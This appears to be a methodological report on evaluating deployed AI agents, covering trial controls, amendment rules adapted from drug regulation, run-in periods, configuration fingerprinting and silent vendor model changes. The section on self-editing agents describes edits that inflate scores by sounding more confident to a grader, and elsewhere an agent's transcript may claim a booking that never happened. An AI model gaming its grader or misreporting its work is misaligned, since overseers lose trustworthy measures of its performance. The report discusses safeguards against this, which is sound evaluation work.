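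Suppose human staff succeed in 80 percent of sessions in the first period and 70 percent in the second, because the requests get harder. Version A falls from 85 to 75 percent, so it stays 5 points ahead of the staff. Version B joins in the second period and succeeds in 78 percent, 8 points ahead of the staff. If the company pools equal numbers of staff sessions from the two periods, the staff average becomes 75 percent and B's lead shrinks to 3 points. In general, the bias from pooling equals the change in the control group's average result between periods multiplied by the share of control sessions that took place before the new version joined.

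Lee and Wason (2020), in *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials*, simulated trials in which a treatment improved the outcome by 0.15 standard deviations and results drifted upwards over time. When three quarters of the controls came from before a sudden shift of 0.08 standard deviations, pooling all the controls overstated the benefit by 0.06, or 40 percent of the true effect. Using only concurrent controls avoided this bias. Adjusting for a straight-line trend worked when the drift was gradual but failed when it was sudden. The same adjustment could fail for AI agents, because a product launch or a new customer can change their workload overnight.

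Lee and Wason advise planning the sample size as if only concurrent controls will count, and comparing the results with and without the older controls. They found that the false-positive rate stays close to its intended level only if the drift is below 0.5 percent of a standard deviation. For an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time, that is 0.2 percentage points, and real workloads probably drift more.

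A more careful method uses version A to estimate how conditions changed. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2021), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, studied a model that treats each period as a separate stratum and assumes that time affects every group equally. It estimates the control's success rate in period 2 as

(1 − ρ) × c₂ + ρ × [c₁ + (a₂ − a₁)]

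where c₁ and c₂ are the control's rates in the two periods, a₁ and a₂ are version A's, and ρ is the weight on the older controls. In the example, version A dropped by 10 points, so the model lowers the staff's earlier 80 percent to 70, which matches their actual rate.

The gain is modest. If A and the control always get equal numbers of sessions, ρ is half the share of control sessions that are non-concurrent, so it can't exceed one half. If half the control sessions are non-concurrent, ρ is 0.25 and the variance of the control estimate falls by 25 percent. B's own results are as noisy as before, so the variance of the comparison falls by less, about 17 percent if B has as many sessions as the control has in total.

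The method also depends on version A staying the same. Suppose the vendor replaces A's model without notice, and A falls to 70 percent instead of 75 in the second period. The statistical model counts the whole 15-point drop as an effect of harder requests and lowers the older staff figure to 65 percent. With ρ at 0.25, B's lead then appears to be 9.25 points instead of the true 8. A team that plans to borrow older controls should keep A on a dated model snapshot throughout.

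Even if A doesn't change, harder requests may affect some groups more than others. When outcomes are either success or failure, the statistical model is reliable only if the odds of success change by the same factor in every group. In the rollout example, both groups lost 25 points, but the agent's odds fell by a factor of 3.8 and the staff's by 3.3. Bofill Roig and colleagues found that such mismatches raised the false-positive rate above 10 percent in their worst simulated cases, instead of the intended 2.5 percent. They also warn of bias when interim results determine where one period ends and the next begins, such as when a team retires a version after a bad week.

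Allowing each group its own time trend avoids the false positives but removes the gain in power, as *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* (2024) also notes. Other methods give older controls less weight the more they differ from concurrent ones. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 43 methodological articles and found that 34 took some form of this approach. A simple version pools the two sets of controls if a test finds no difference between them, but with a small sample the test can easily miss a drift that matters. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) found that limiting the weight of older controls reduces the excess of false positives when trends differ between groups.

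The review also covered 37 regulatory guidelines, mostly about historical or external controls. In 30 of them, regulators questioned whether such controls are comparable, and in 12 they accepted them for rare diseases, where patients are scarce. Evaluators have little reason to risk using such controls for an agent with thousands of sessions a week. Using them makes more sense when each session takes days or requires an expensive human expert.

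### A sales agent frozen for five months

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) avoided most of these problems by not changing the agent. The trial tested Javo, a sales agent for websites, on 100 sites from May 1 to September 30, 2026. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, Javo, or an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, a fourth group could chat with the site's own staff.

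Tannenbaum froze Javo's model on April 24 and the prompts on April 28, and pinned GPT-5.2 to one version. Both agents ran in the same scaffold, with the same tools, screen design and site prompt, although the GPT-5.2 agent got an extra block of sales advice. Both used a product catalogue that was refreshed every 24 hours. Returning visitors always saw the same option.

For two months before the start, the sites recorded visits without any agent. This allowed an *A/A test*, which compares groups that receive identical treatment and so should find no difference. The assignment and logging system passed on 98 of the 100 sites. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about five sites would fail by chance, so two failures are no cause for concern.

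Tannenbaum estimated the agent's effect at each site and averaged the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This follows the same logic as comparing within periods. Javo got twice as many visitors as the group without an agent on most sites, but three times as many on the sites with human staff, so pooling all visitors would have mixed the agent's effect with differences between sites.

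Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent compared with no agent (95 percent interval 5.1 to 14.9). Among visitors who started a chat, 21.6 percent more bought something or became a qualified lead with Javo than with GPT-5.2. Visitors sent their first message before either model had written anything, and almost identical shares did so (8.07 and 8.06 percent), so restricting the comparison to people who chatted is unlikely to have spoiled the randomisation. The comparison with human staff is weaker, because only 5.80 percent of visitors started a chat with them. In that comparison, the success rate was 11.26 percent for Javo, at $0.06 per conversation, and 11.20 percent for staff, at $3.40.

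The results warrant caution, partly because Tannenbaum founded the company that operates Javo, recruited many of the sites through a network of clients and agencies, and claims no study registration or independent statistical review. The plan allowed Javo to fall up to 10 percent short of human staff and still count as no worse, but the results use a limit of 7 percent. Javo meets both limits. Javo's revenue per visitor was 16.9 percent higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's but only 10.0 percent higher than with no agent. Together, these estimates surprisingly imply that adding the GPT-5.2 agent cut revenue per visitor by about 6 percent, even though 92 percent of visitors never wrote to it.

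As with any locked agent, the result covers only the versions tested, and Tannenbaum acknowledges that a newer general-purpose model could close the gap.

### When people refuse the control condition

A control group can also fail because participants no longer accept its conditions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem while measuring how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. Its first study, which had 16 developers according to Fortune, used data from February to June 2025. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent.

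A second study began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and covered more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do before it was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. METR (2026) reports that time per task fell with AI by 18 percent among returning developers (interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase) and by 4 percent among new recruits (interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase).

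METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the developers had come to depend on the tools. Some declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said in surveys that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger.

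Holding back a task before the random draw leaves a fair comparison, but only for the tasks that remain. Dropping a task after the draw damages the comparison itself. This also happened, as some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, explores how much the selection might matter. It deliberately chooses values that favour high speedups and gets a speedup of 20 percent, compared with 6 percent overall in the data.

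If a company keeps some users on an old agent, those users may likewise leave or take their hardest requests elsewhere once they hear that others have a better one. The company should track every user it assigned, including those who stop sending requests, and check whether more users drop out of one group than another. The risk is smaller when users don't know that another version exists.

METR is considering several ways to fix its study design. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to accept the control condition. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would no longer come from their own work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also make them less selective about the tasks they submit, but METR expects that even more developers would refuse to take part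 and that the study would be less able to detect an effect.

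## Amendment rules: which changes are allowed and what each one triggers

Comparing an agent with a control within each period only works if the team knows which changes start a new period. If the team decides this on the day of each change, after seeing the latest results, it may dismiss a bad week as a startup problem and keep a good one. The protocol should therefore state in advance which changes the team may make, who approves them, and what happens to the data after each one. Drug and device regulators have written similar rules, which are a useful starting point, although they exist largely to protect patients.

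### Planned adaptations and other changes

*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft ICH guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration published for comment. It defines an adaptive trial as one whose protocol, written before the trial starts, allows for changes based on interim analysis of the participants' data. The draft excludes unplanned changes, such as an amendment that a monitoring committee proposes after seeing unexpected interim results. It also excludes routine monitoring of things like enrolment and data quality, and changes based entirely on outside information.

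| Change to a support agent | Planned in the protocol? | Based on the run's results? | Adaptation under E20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a version that succeeds in fewer than half of its first 100 sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite the prompt after a bad week | No | Yes | No |
| Adopt a new snapshot once it passes 200 test tasks | Yes | No | No |
| Replace a model that the vendor is retiring | No | No | No |
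| Repair the logging after a routine check finds missing records | No | No | No |

A change outside the guideline may still be acceptable. For example, adopting a model snapshot that has passed the test tasks threatens the result less than rewriting the prompt after a bad week. The test tasks aren't part of the run, so the decision to adopt the snapshot can't be a reaction to a chance cluster of failures among real users.

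The guideline fits agents imperfectly because most of its adaptations change the trial, not the drug. Its closest equivalent to a version change is a choice between two doses at an interim analysis, and ICH asks that everything the trial might end up estimating be specified beforehand. A team could follow this pattern by writing two prompts before the run and dropping the worse one after 300 sessions. A protocol that only permits a rewrite in week six doesn't fit, because nobody knows in advance what the new prompt will contain.

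Under the draft, the protocol must state the number and timing of interim looks, the type of adaptation, the decision rule and the statistical methods. Ordinary methods are inadequate because, as FDA notes, they can more than double the false-positive rate when researchers change a trial's size based on the interim effect. Adaptations are of little use when outcomes arrive slowly. If success means that a customer doesn't complain again within 30 days, a four-week run will end before the first outcome arrives.

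How strictly a team has to follow its own rule is less clear. The draft calls the rule "anticipated" and recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the researchers depart from it. In its example, two doses prove similarly effective, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem, which a rule based only on effectiveness would not account for. In the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received* (2026), the drug industry federation EFPIA objects that this flexibility leaves readers unsure whether a design is fixed or just a range of options. EFPIA also argues that methods which tolerate departures may be so conservative that they cancel out the benefit of adapting. For an agent evaluation, it seems reasonable to bind the team to its rule except where safety is at stake, and to write that exception into the protocol.

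ICH endorsed the draft on June 25, 2025, and FDA labels its edition "Not for implementation". According to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, a notice from the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, the ICH assembly finalised a different guideline in June 2026 and planned to meet again in November. Anyone relying on the exact wording should check whether a final text has replaced the draft.

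### How US rules treat amendments

US regulations deal with the unplanned changes that E20 leaves out. For drug trials in the later phases of testing, 21 CFR 312.30 requires a company to submit a protocol change to FDA if the change significantly affects participants' safety, the scope of the study or its scientific quality. An ethics board must also approve the change before it takes effect. However, if a change removes an apparent immediate hazard to participants, the company can make it at once and notify FDA and the ethics board afterwards.

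The rules for device trials, in 21 CFR 812.35, have more levels. Significant changes to the device or the study plan need FDA's approval first. In an emergency, an investigator can depart from the plan to protect a participant's life or physical well-being, but the sponsor must report it within five working days. Five-day notice is also enough for small improvements to the device made in response to information gathered during the study, as long as they don't significantly change its design or basic principles of operation. Sponsors can report some minor changes in the annual report.

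An evaluator can borrow the levels and the hazard exception, but shouldn't sort changes by size alone. A small prompt edit made in response to the study's own results is the kind of change most likely to produce an illusory gain through regression to the mean, even though it looks like an improvement that needs only a notice.

FDA's *predetermined change control plan* for AI-enabled medical devices comes closest to what an agent team needs. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device and can later make the changes it covers without a new application. The plan has three parts: a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For the support agent, the description might be "replace the model with a newer snapshot from the same vendor". The protocol would contain the 200 test tasks, the pass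 mark and the steps for restoring the old model. The assessment would cover what might go wrong for customers. An evaluator has to add a fourth part on how each modification affects the data, because even a change cleared in advance produces a new version.

### Four responses to a change

An evaluation protocol can assign each kind of change to one of four responses. The lightest is to *log and continue*. The team records the change and pools the sessions before and after it, treating the old and new versions of the agent as equivalent. Under *analysis by version*, the team closes the current period, opens a new one and keeps the results separate until the final analysis. In a *side-by-side run*, randomly chosen users stay on the old version for a fixed time while the others get the new one. In a *restart*, the team opens a new measurement window and still reports the earlier sessions, but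 no longer counts them towards the headline figure.

The team has to restart the run if a change alters the task, the kind of user or the definition of success, because the evaluation would then address a different question. If not, and the change can't plausibly affect any outcome, a log entry is enough. For other changes, the best response is a side-by-side run if the old version is still available and safe, and analysis by version if it isn't. Changes that the protocol doesn't mention should get at least analysis by version, so that the team doesn't log them as harmless by default.

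Side-by-side runs are informative but need many sessions. If 100 sessions a week are split evenly between two versions for four weeks, each version gets 200. If both succeed about 70 percent of the time, the 95 percent margin on the difference is about nine percentage points either way. The run would reveal a disastrous update but could easily miss a five-point loss.

Lopez-Alcalde, Wieland and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions*, offer some guidance on when a change is too big to simply log and continue. After a two-hour workshop with 11 researchers, they drew up 17 recommendations for trials of health apps, including one on updates. Under that recommendation, researchers should plan in the protocol how they will manage updates, and report which version they tested, which key components changed, why and how often. They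 should also say which changes were major and separate technical updates from content changes, so that readers can judge whether the app has become a different intervention. This is expert opinion, and the workshop didn't test whether the distinction works in practice.

The distinction is harder to apply to agents, as a trial of an AI coach illustrates. *The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness* (Pentikäinen, Strömmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for this trial of 165 inactive adults. One group gets a smart ring made by Oura, another gets the ring and supervised interval training, and the third gets the ring and an AI coach. The coach's prompt, model weights and recommendation algorithms are to stay fixed throughout. Oura's engineers log the identifier and release date of each software build, with a short description of what it changes.

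The plan still allows routine app updates, including small improvements to how data "are structured or presented to the model". Pentikäinen and colleagues expect that these won't alter the substance of the advice. They may be right, but a language model can respond differently to the same facts in a different layout. A safer rule would require analysis by version for any change to what the model reads, even if engineers consider it technical.

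The plan has two further weaknesses. Oura will review its engineering records later to find out which updates affected the coach. Classifying each update when it is released would prevent the results from influencing the classification. The protocol also describes the frozen build as active from October 2024 to May 2025, although data collection was due to run until early 2026. The log is still a good precedent, because without one nobody could check whether the coach had stayed the same.

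### When to start again

A trial of a mindfulness programme for children with epilepsy and their parents shows when a restart makes sense (*A live-online mindfulness-based intervention for children living with epilepsy and their families*, 2020). Puka, Bax and colleagues planned to deliver the eight weekly sessions in person. They had already randomised 12 participants, who took part in person, when the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to move the programme online. They decided to keep these participants' data separate from later participants' data, drew up a new randomisation list and kept the full target of 100 for the online programme.

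The decision is easy to defend. The trial was mainly meant to test whether the programme was feasible, and running it online is different from running it in a room. The reason for the change came from outside the trial, and the researchers had planned no interim analyses, so they weren't discarding data because of disappointing early results. They also lost little data, since 12 participants are few compared with 100. If the pandemic had arrived after 80 participants, they would have been under much more pressure to keep the old data, so it helps to set the rule before anyone knows how much data it will exclude.

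Puka and colleagues had amended the protocol once before without reporting a restart. Originally, families had to be available for two eight-week blocks, because nobody knew in advance which group they would join. Dropping this requirement filled the sessions faster. The programme stayed the same, but the change may have brought in busier families. If an agent evaluation made a similar change to who can use the agent, its results would need to be analysed by version.

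### Five changes to a support agent

Suppose the support agent runs for twelve weeks at 100 sessions a week, and a randomised group of customers gets human staff over the same dates. The protocol might handle five changes as follows.

| Change | Response | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in the heading of the chat window | Log and continue | Records the fix and its date |
| The vendor announces that it will retire the model in four weeks | Side-by-side run, then analysis by version | Splits customers between the old and new models until the old one disappears |
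| A prompt rewrite after a bad week | Side-by-side run | Keeps a random half of customers on the old prompt for four weeks |
| A new tool that lets the agent issue refunds | Restart | Opens a new measurement window once the tool works |
| An urgent fix after the agent reveals a customer's address | Analysis by version | Installs the fix for everyone at once and seeks approval afterwards |

The typo is harmless because the model never sees the heading. A typo in the prompt might make no difference either, but passing the 200 test tasks wouldn't prove that, because a test of that size can miss a loss of several points. Analyzing the results by version has little downside here, since the human staff still provide a concurrent control.

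If the vendor retires the model without notice, the team has no time to run the old and new models side by side, so it analyzes the results by version instead. It can still compare the agent with human staff, but it cannot directly compare the two models. The team can make this problem less likely by preparing a replacement model before the run starts and checking the vendor's retirement dates.

When a team changes the prompt after a bad week, running the old and new prompts side by side guards against mistaking regression to the mean for an improvement. The bad week stays in the old prompt's record. The team should also fix the length of the comparison in advance, or it may stop as soon as the new prompt is ahead.

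A new tool doesn't always require restarting the evaluation. If it only looks up orders faster, the agent is still doing the same job, and a side-by-side run will show whether the tool helps. A tool that issues refunds does require a restart if the agent previously passed those requests to staff, because it changes which tasks the agent completes, what counts as success and how much harm a mistake can do.

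The hazard exception in the drug rules applies to the privacy fix, so the team can protect people first and do the paperwork later. A side-by-side run would mean knowingly leaving some customers exposed. The protocol should set a deadline for the paperwork, say two working days, and require whoever used the exception to describe the hazard. Otherwise people will call changes urgent to avoid the approval process. Suspending the whole run is a separate decision, and the protocol needs a halting rule for it.

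### Who approves a change

Whoever approves changes shouldn't see results by arm, because they would have a reason to approve a restart if they knew the agent was behind and to call the same change trivial if they knew it was ahead.

Suppose the agent's true success rate is 70 percent, and after 100 sessions a change arrives that could justify either restarting the evaluation or logging the change and continuing. The approver restarts if the agent has succeeded in fewer than 70 sessions and otherwise continues. Either way, the final figure covers 200 sessions. It will average about 70.9 percent, even though the change had no effect on the success rate and every session in the figure is genuine. This 0.9-point bias is small, but every ambiguous change gives the approver another such choice.

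Engineers have to read transcripts of failures to repair the agent, so the team can have someone else approve changes. An engineer proposes the change, states whether results prompted it and suggests which response the protocol prescribes. The approver sees only this proposal, the results on the test tasks, and operational figures, such as crashes and missing records, for all arms combined. The approver may still infer some results, for example that a request to rewrite the prompt followed a bad week, but doesn't see the comparison between arms that the evaluation is meant to settle.

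Planned adaptations need a different arrangement, because someone has to look at the results to apply the rule. In drug trials, an independent committee often does this. The FDA advises companies to discuss the possible adaptations with the committee in detail beforehand, so that its members understand and support the rules. A small company could give the task to an analyst outside the agent team, who reports only the decision, such as "withdraw version B", and keeps the figures private until the evaluation ends.

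Approval also needs a written record. An entry that the approver signs before the change goes live is stronger evidence than one reconstructed a month later. ACRO, which represents companies that run trials for drug makers, asks for clearer expectations on version control and on whether outsiders can audit digital systems in its comments to EMA on E20.

### Run-in periods

Many changes in the first weeks of a run repair defects that only real use exposes. A *run-in period* gives the team time for these repairs before the measurement window opens. Real users work with the agent, and the team can change it as often as it likes because none of these sessions count toward the results. This fits with E20, which says that adaptations shouldn't replace exploratory work. A drug company that hasn't tested enough doses should test more before its main trial. Similarly, a team still choosing between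 five prompts isn't ready to start measuring.

The protocol has to specify in advance when the run-in ends, either by date or by a condition such as ten days in a row without a crash or a lost record. If the team decides afterwards, it can relabel a bad first fortnight as run-in and remove those failures from the result. A long run-in is less of a problem, since nothing in it counts, provided the team doesn't wait for an easy period to start counting results.

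A run-in can also be used to collect baseline measurements. In the smart-ring trial, participants wear the ring for about two weeks before the intervention so that its software can record each person's baseline. The two agent-free months before the Javo trial had a similar purpose. Neither period gave the developers practice with live users, so neither would have exposed defects that appear once an agent starts talking to people.

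Leaving out the run-in also changes what the result describes. Customers who found the agent hopeless in the first week may have left, and those who stayed have learned how to phrase their requests. A success rate measured after that will be too optimistic for a company introducing the agent to new customers. The team can reduce this bias by randomising new customers when the window opens and by reporting how many people left during the run-in. If the agent keeps notes, the team should also state in the protocol whether it starts the window with its run-in notes or an empty memory.

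### Agents that rewrite their own prompts

The four responses depend on changes being infrequent enough for someone to approve each one. An agent that edits its own prompt after every ten sessions would go through 100 versions in 1,000 sessions. Ten sessions per version would be too few for analysis by version, and a side-by-side run for every edit would be impractical.

When a model edits the agent automatically, the team can switch the editing off at the start of the measurement window and evaluate the current version. The result is clear, but it may describe an agent that customers never use, because the company will presumably switch the editing back on. Alternatively, the team can test the update procedure along with the agent, as in the estimand that describes a service maintained under stated rules. The protocol then fixes which model writes the edits, how often it does so, what it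 can read and which parts of the agent it can change. The team logs edits within these limits and takes no further action. It treats a change to the limits like any other amendment.

Testing a procedure requires repeating it. A single agent that edits itself for twelve weeks follows one path, and an unlucky edit in week one may affect everything after it. Even thousands of sessions on that path are weak evidence of how another copy would develop. If the company instead runs 20 separate copies for 20 groups of customers, it can see how much they diverge. The number of copies then limits the precision of the result, as the number of workers did in the Alibaba experiment.

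The update procedure can include a test for each edit. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes a procedure in which the agent can suggest any change but doesn't control the test. The procedure freezes the candidate and tries it on new tasks that weren't used to create it. The candidate must beat the current version by a set margin on at least one main objective, and it can't fall more than a set amount below a fixed reference version on a list of protected abilities. It must also pass every mandatory check, such as one on which tools it can use, however high its scores. A candidate that passes goes to a limited share of users and can't edit itself during that time, so that the version being observed remains the one that passed.

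The fixed reference prevents a slow decline that comparisons with the previous version would miss. If each of twenty edits lowers the score by half a point, no single comparison will look alarming, but the agent will end up ten points worse. The same can happen with twenty human edits that a team logs as harmless. Replacing the reference makes such a decline possible again, so Lonkar requires testing the new reference against the old one and adds up the tolerances. If the agent can be 2 points below the current reference, and each of three replacements could be 1 point below the one before, the agent may be up to 5 points worse than the original.

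Repeated testing also gives bad edits repeated chances to pass by luck. Lonkar handles this by setting a total probability of error, such as 5 percent, and giving candidate number j the share

6 / (π² × j²)

These shares add up to 1 however many candidates the agent produces. The first candidate gets 61 percent of the total and the tenth gets 0.6 percent, so later candidates need stronger evidence. The agent can't reset the count after a rejection.

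An edit may also raise the agent's score without improving its work, for example by making its answers sound more confident to the grader. Lonkar therefore checks the grader against a more trusted procedure, such as human review, on a separate sample for every candidate edit. In a simulation of 3,000 campaigns with ten candidates each, half of the candidates on average were harmful, and the grader overrated every candidate by 25 points on a 100-point scale. At least one harmful candidate passed in 2,997 campaigns without the check and in none with it.

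This protection takes a lot of data. With 5,000 test tasks and another 5,000 for checking the grader, the procedure accepted only 53 to 76 percent of the good candidates, although each was a 25-point improvement. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them. The support agent would take almost two years to supply 10,000 live sessions for one candidate. The method is therefore practical only if a team can generate test tasks easily or uses less cautious statistics. Its current error bounds allow for the worst possible spread of scores. Lonkar didn't try the method on a real agent.

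A team that adopts such a test has to include it in the protocol, because the test helps determine which agent users get. If the team lowers the pass mark in week six because too few edits are passing, it is changing the procedure in response to the procedure's own results. It should then run copies with the old and new pass marks side by side, as it would for a rewritten prompt.

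## What to record, and how to notice unannounced changes

The amendment rules cover only the changes a team knows about. An engineer can forget to log a prompt edit, a software library can update automatically, and a vendor can alter a model without telling its customers. Automatic records of every session's configuration will reveal the prompt edit and the library update. The vendor's change may not appear in those records, so the team also has to keep testing the model throughout the run.

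### What each session's record should hold

| Part | What to store |
|---|---|
| Model | The name requested and the name returned, for every call, and the platform that served it |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, output limit and so on, including defaults the team never set |
| Prompt | The template, and the full text the model received |
| Tools | Names, descriptions and input formats, exactly as the model sees them |
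| Scaffold | The build of the code and the versions of all its libraries |
| Resources | Guaranteed memory and processing power, the limit at which the system kills a task, and time limits |
| Memory | A copy of the agent's notes at the start of the session |

The record also needs the session's start and end times, transcript and outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its transcript by saying it has booked the flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, which the transcript can't confirm. The log should also include sessions that never started. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it evaluated two models, because of infrastructure problems.

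A team will have hundreds of such records, too many to compare by eye, so it can use a hash function, the same tool that assigns users to versions, to reduce each one to a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single comma gives a completely different code. The team first writes each part of the configuration in a fixed format, with the settings in alphabetical order, so that identical settings always produce identical text. It then hashes each part separately, joins the codes in a fixed order and hashes the joined text. The final code is the version's *fingerprint*. When two fingerprints differ, the team can compare the codes for the separate parts to find which part changed.

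The prompt's template goes into the fingerprint, but the customer's name and today's date don't, or every session would count as a new version. The same goes for notes the agent writes about its customers. The returned model name does go in, which means that the scaffold can only complete the fingerprint when the session ends. It should flag any session in which more than one model answered.

The scaffold can then check each fingerprint against a list of approved versions. If a fingerprint isn't on the list, someone changed the agent without an amendment, and the team finds out the same day. If the team restores an old prompt and nothing else has changed, the fingerprint will match the old one.

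### Evidence that each part moves results

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered the plan and ran each question three times. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, the same model serves as planner, actor and a rater that checks the answer. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56 percent right with ReAct and 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater.

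The 28 points can't all be attributed to the scaffold's loop, because the tools also differed. Starace had planned to give every scaffold the same tools, but ReAct kept a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two scaffolds had the same tools, and Opus's scores with them were less than two points apart. But with those two scaffolds, Claude Haiku 4.5's scores differed by 25 points on the easier questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's differed by 11 on the harder ones. So the loop alone can change scores a great deal, depending on the model.

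During the run, Anthropic's interface began returning an error code that Anthropic's software library couldn't read. Starace flagged 314 failed attempts, all with Anthropic models. The 28-point gap excludes these attempts, and counting them as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. It isn't obvious which figure is better, because the error arose when the agent fetched web pages, and questions that need many pages may also be harder. Starace could report both figures because the logs had kept the errors.

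The study shows why the record should include settings left at their defaults as well. Starace had planned to switch on the models' reasoning mode, but its cost looked unpredictable in pilot runs. Starace left the setting blank in the final runs, and the evaluation software treats a blank as off. Someone who read only the plan would think the models were tested with reasoning on.

Scaffolds matter less in some settings. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four sets of safety questions, asking each question directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. ReAct and a scaffold with a built-in critic each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points on average. But the models called a tool in just 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct records that show whether one was called, so ReAct was often little different from asking directly. Map-reduce,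 a scaffold that splits a question into parts and sends them to separate calls, lowered the share by 7.3 points. Most of those calls never received the multiple-choice options, which probably explains much of the drop.

The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user by agreeing, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A team that found a scaffold change harmless with one model would need to retest it after switching to another.

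Gringras discarded 2,000 answers credited to Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. These were all the Gemini answers to the flattery questions, so the study has no Gemini result for them. Gringras discarded another 66 answers because the stored prompt belonged to a different question. Without records of the served model's name and the full prompt, both errors would have stayed in the results. Parsing failures also varied by platform. The scoring software couldn't parse 3.0 percent of Gemini's multiple-choice answers when they came through OpenRouter, which resells access to models, compared with 0.6 percent on each of Google's own two platforms.

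Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* provides the best evidence on computing resources. Anthropic ran one Claude model on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources, keeping the scaffold and tasks the same. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended amounts strictly enforced. Increasing resources up to three times those amounts mainly prevented crashes and barely changed the score. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks it couldn't solve before, for example by installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

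Anthropic recommends specifying both the resources guaranteed to a task and the limit at which the system kills it, and a live evaluation should record these. A change in server memory will hardly affect a support agent that only looks up orders, but it might affect one that runs code for its users. The engineers who resize that agent's servers may not think of this as changing the agent.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

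A fingerprint covers only what the team can record. If the vendor alters the model and keeps the name, the fingerprint stays the same.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June release wrapped its code in formatting marks that the test didn't strip out. The second drop showed that the model's behaviour had changed, but it was poor evidence that the model had become worse at programming.

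The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested two releases of Claude 3.5, from July and October 2024, and the overall score rose from 69.7 to 75.2 percent. Most of the rise came from a 17-point gain on one set of translated questions, which Moëll and colleagues consider their least reliable set. On emergency medicine the newer release scored about 4 points lower, which would have mattered to a hospital that had approved "Claude 3.5" for emergency questions.

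Choosing a snapshot protects a team from this kind of swap, but a model's name doesn't always show whether it is a snapshot. According to Starace, recent Anthropic models have undated names that still refer to a fixed snapshot, while Gemini's preview models have no identifier more exact than the preview name. Teams therefore need to check the vendor's documentation for each model.

Even a true snapshot's output depends on the machines and software that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults that degraded Claude's answers for several weeks. From August 5, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but reached 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31, after a routine load-balancing change. On August 25, a faulty setting made some models insert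 Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. A software update in the same week exposed a compiler bug that sometimes made the system exclude the most likely next word from its choices.

Even a 0.8 percent misrouting rate can affect many sessions, because agents make many calls. If a session has 50 calls and each has an independent 0.8 percent chance of going to the wrong server, about a third of sessions will have at least one misrouted call. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so the fault affected fewer sessions than that, but more calls in each. The rate also varied by platform. It never exceeded 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, and it stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

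Anthropic's own evaluations missed these faults. The company blames noisy tests and Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, and says it was slow to connect users' complaints with specific changes. A vendor can overlook a fault for weeks, so its customers can't count on hearing about one promptly.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a later episode to a different cause, three changes to the company's coding agent. The interface that developers use to call the models directly was unaffected. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium, with a notice in the product. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing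 had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3 percent drop on one test, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. A company that builds on a vendor's finished agent therefore has to monitor changes to the scaffold as well as the model.

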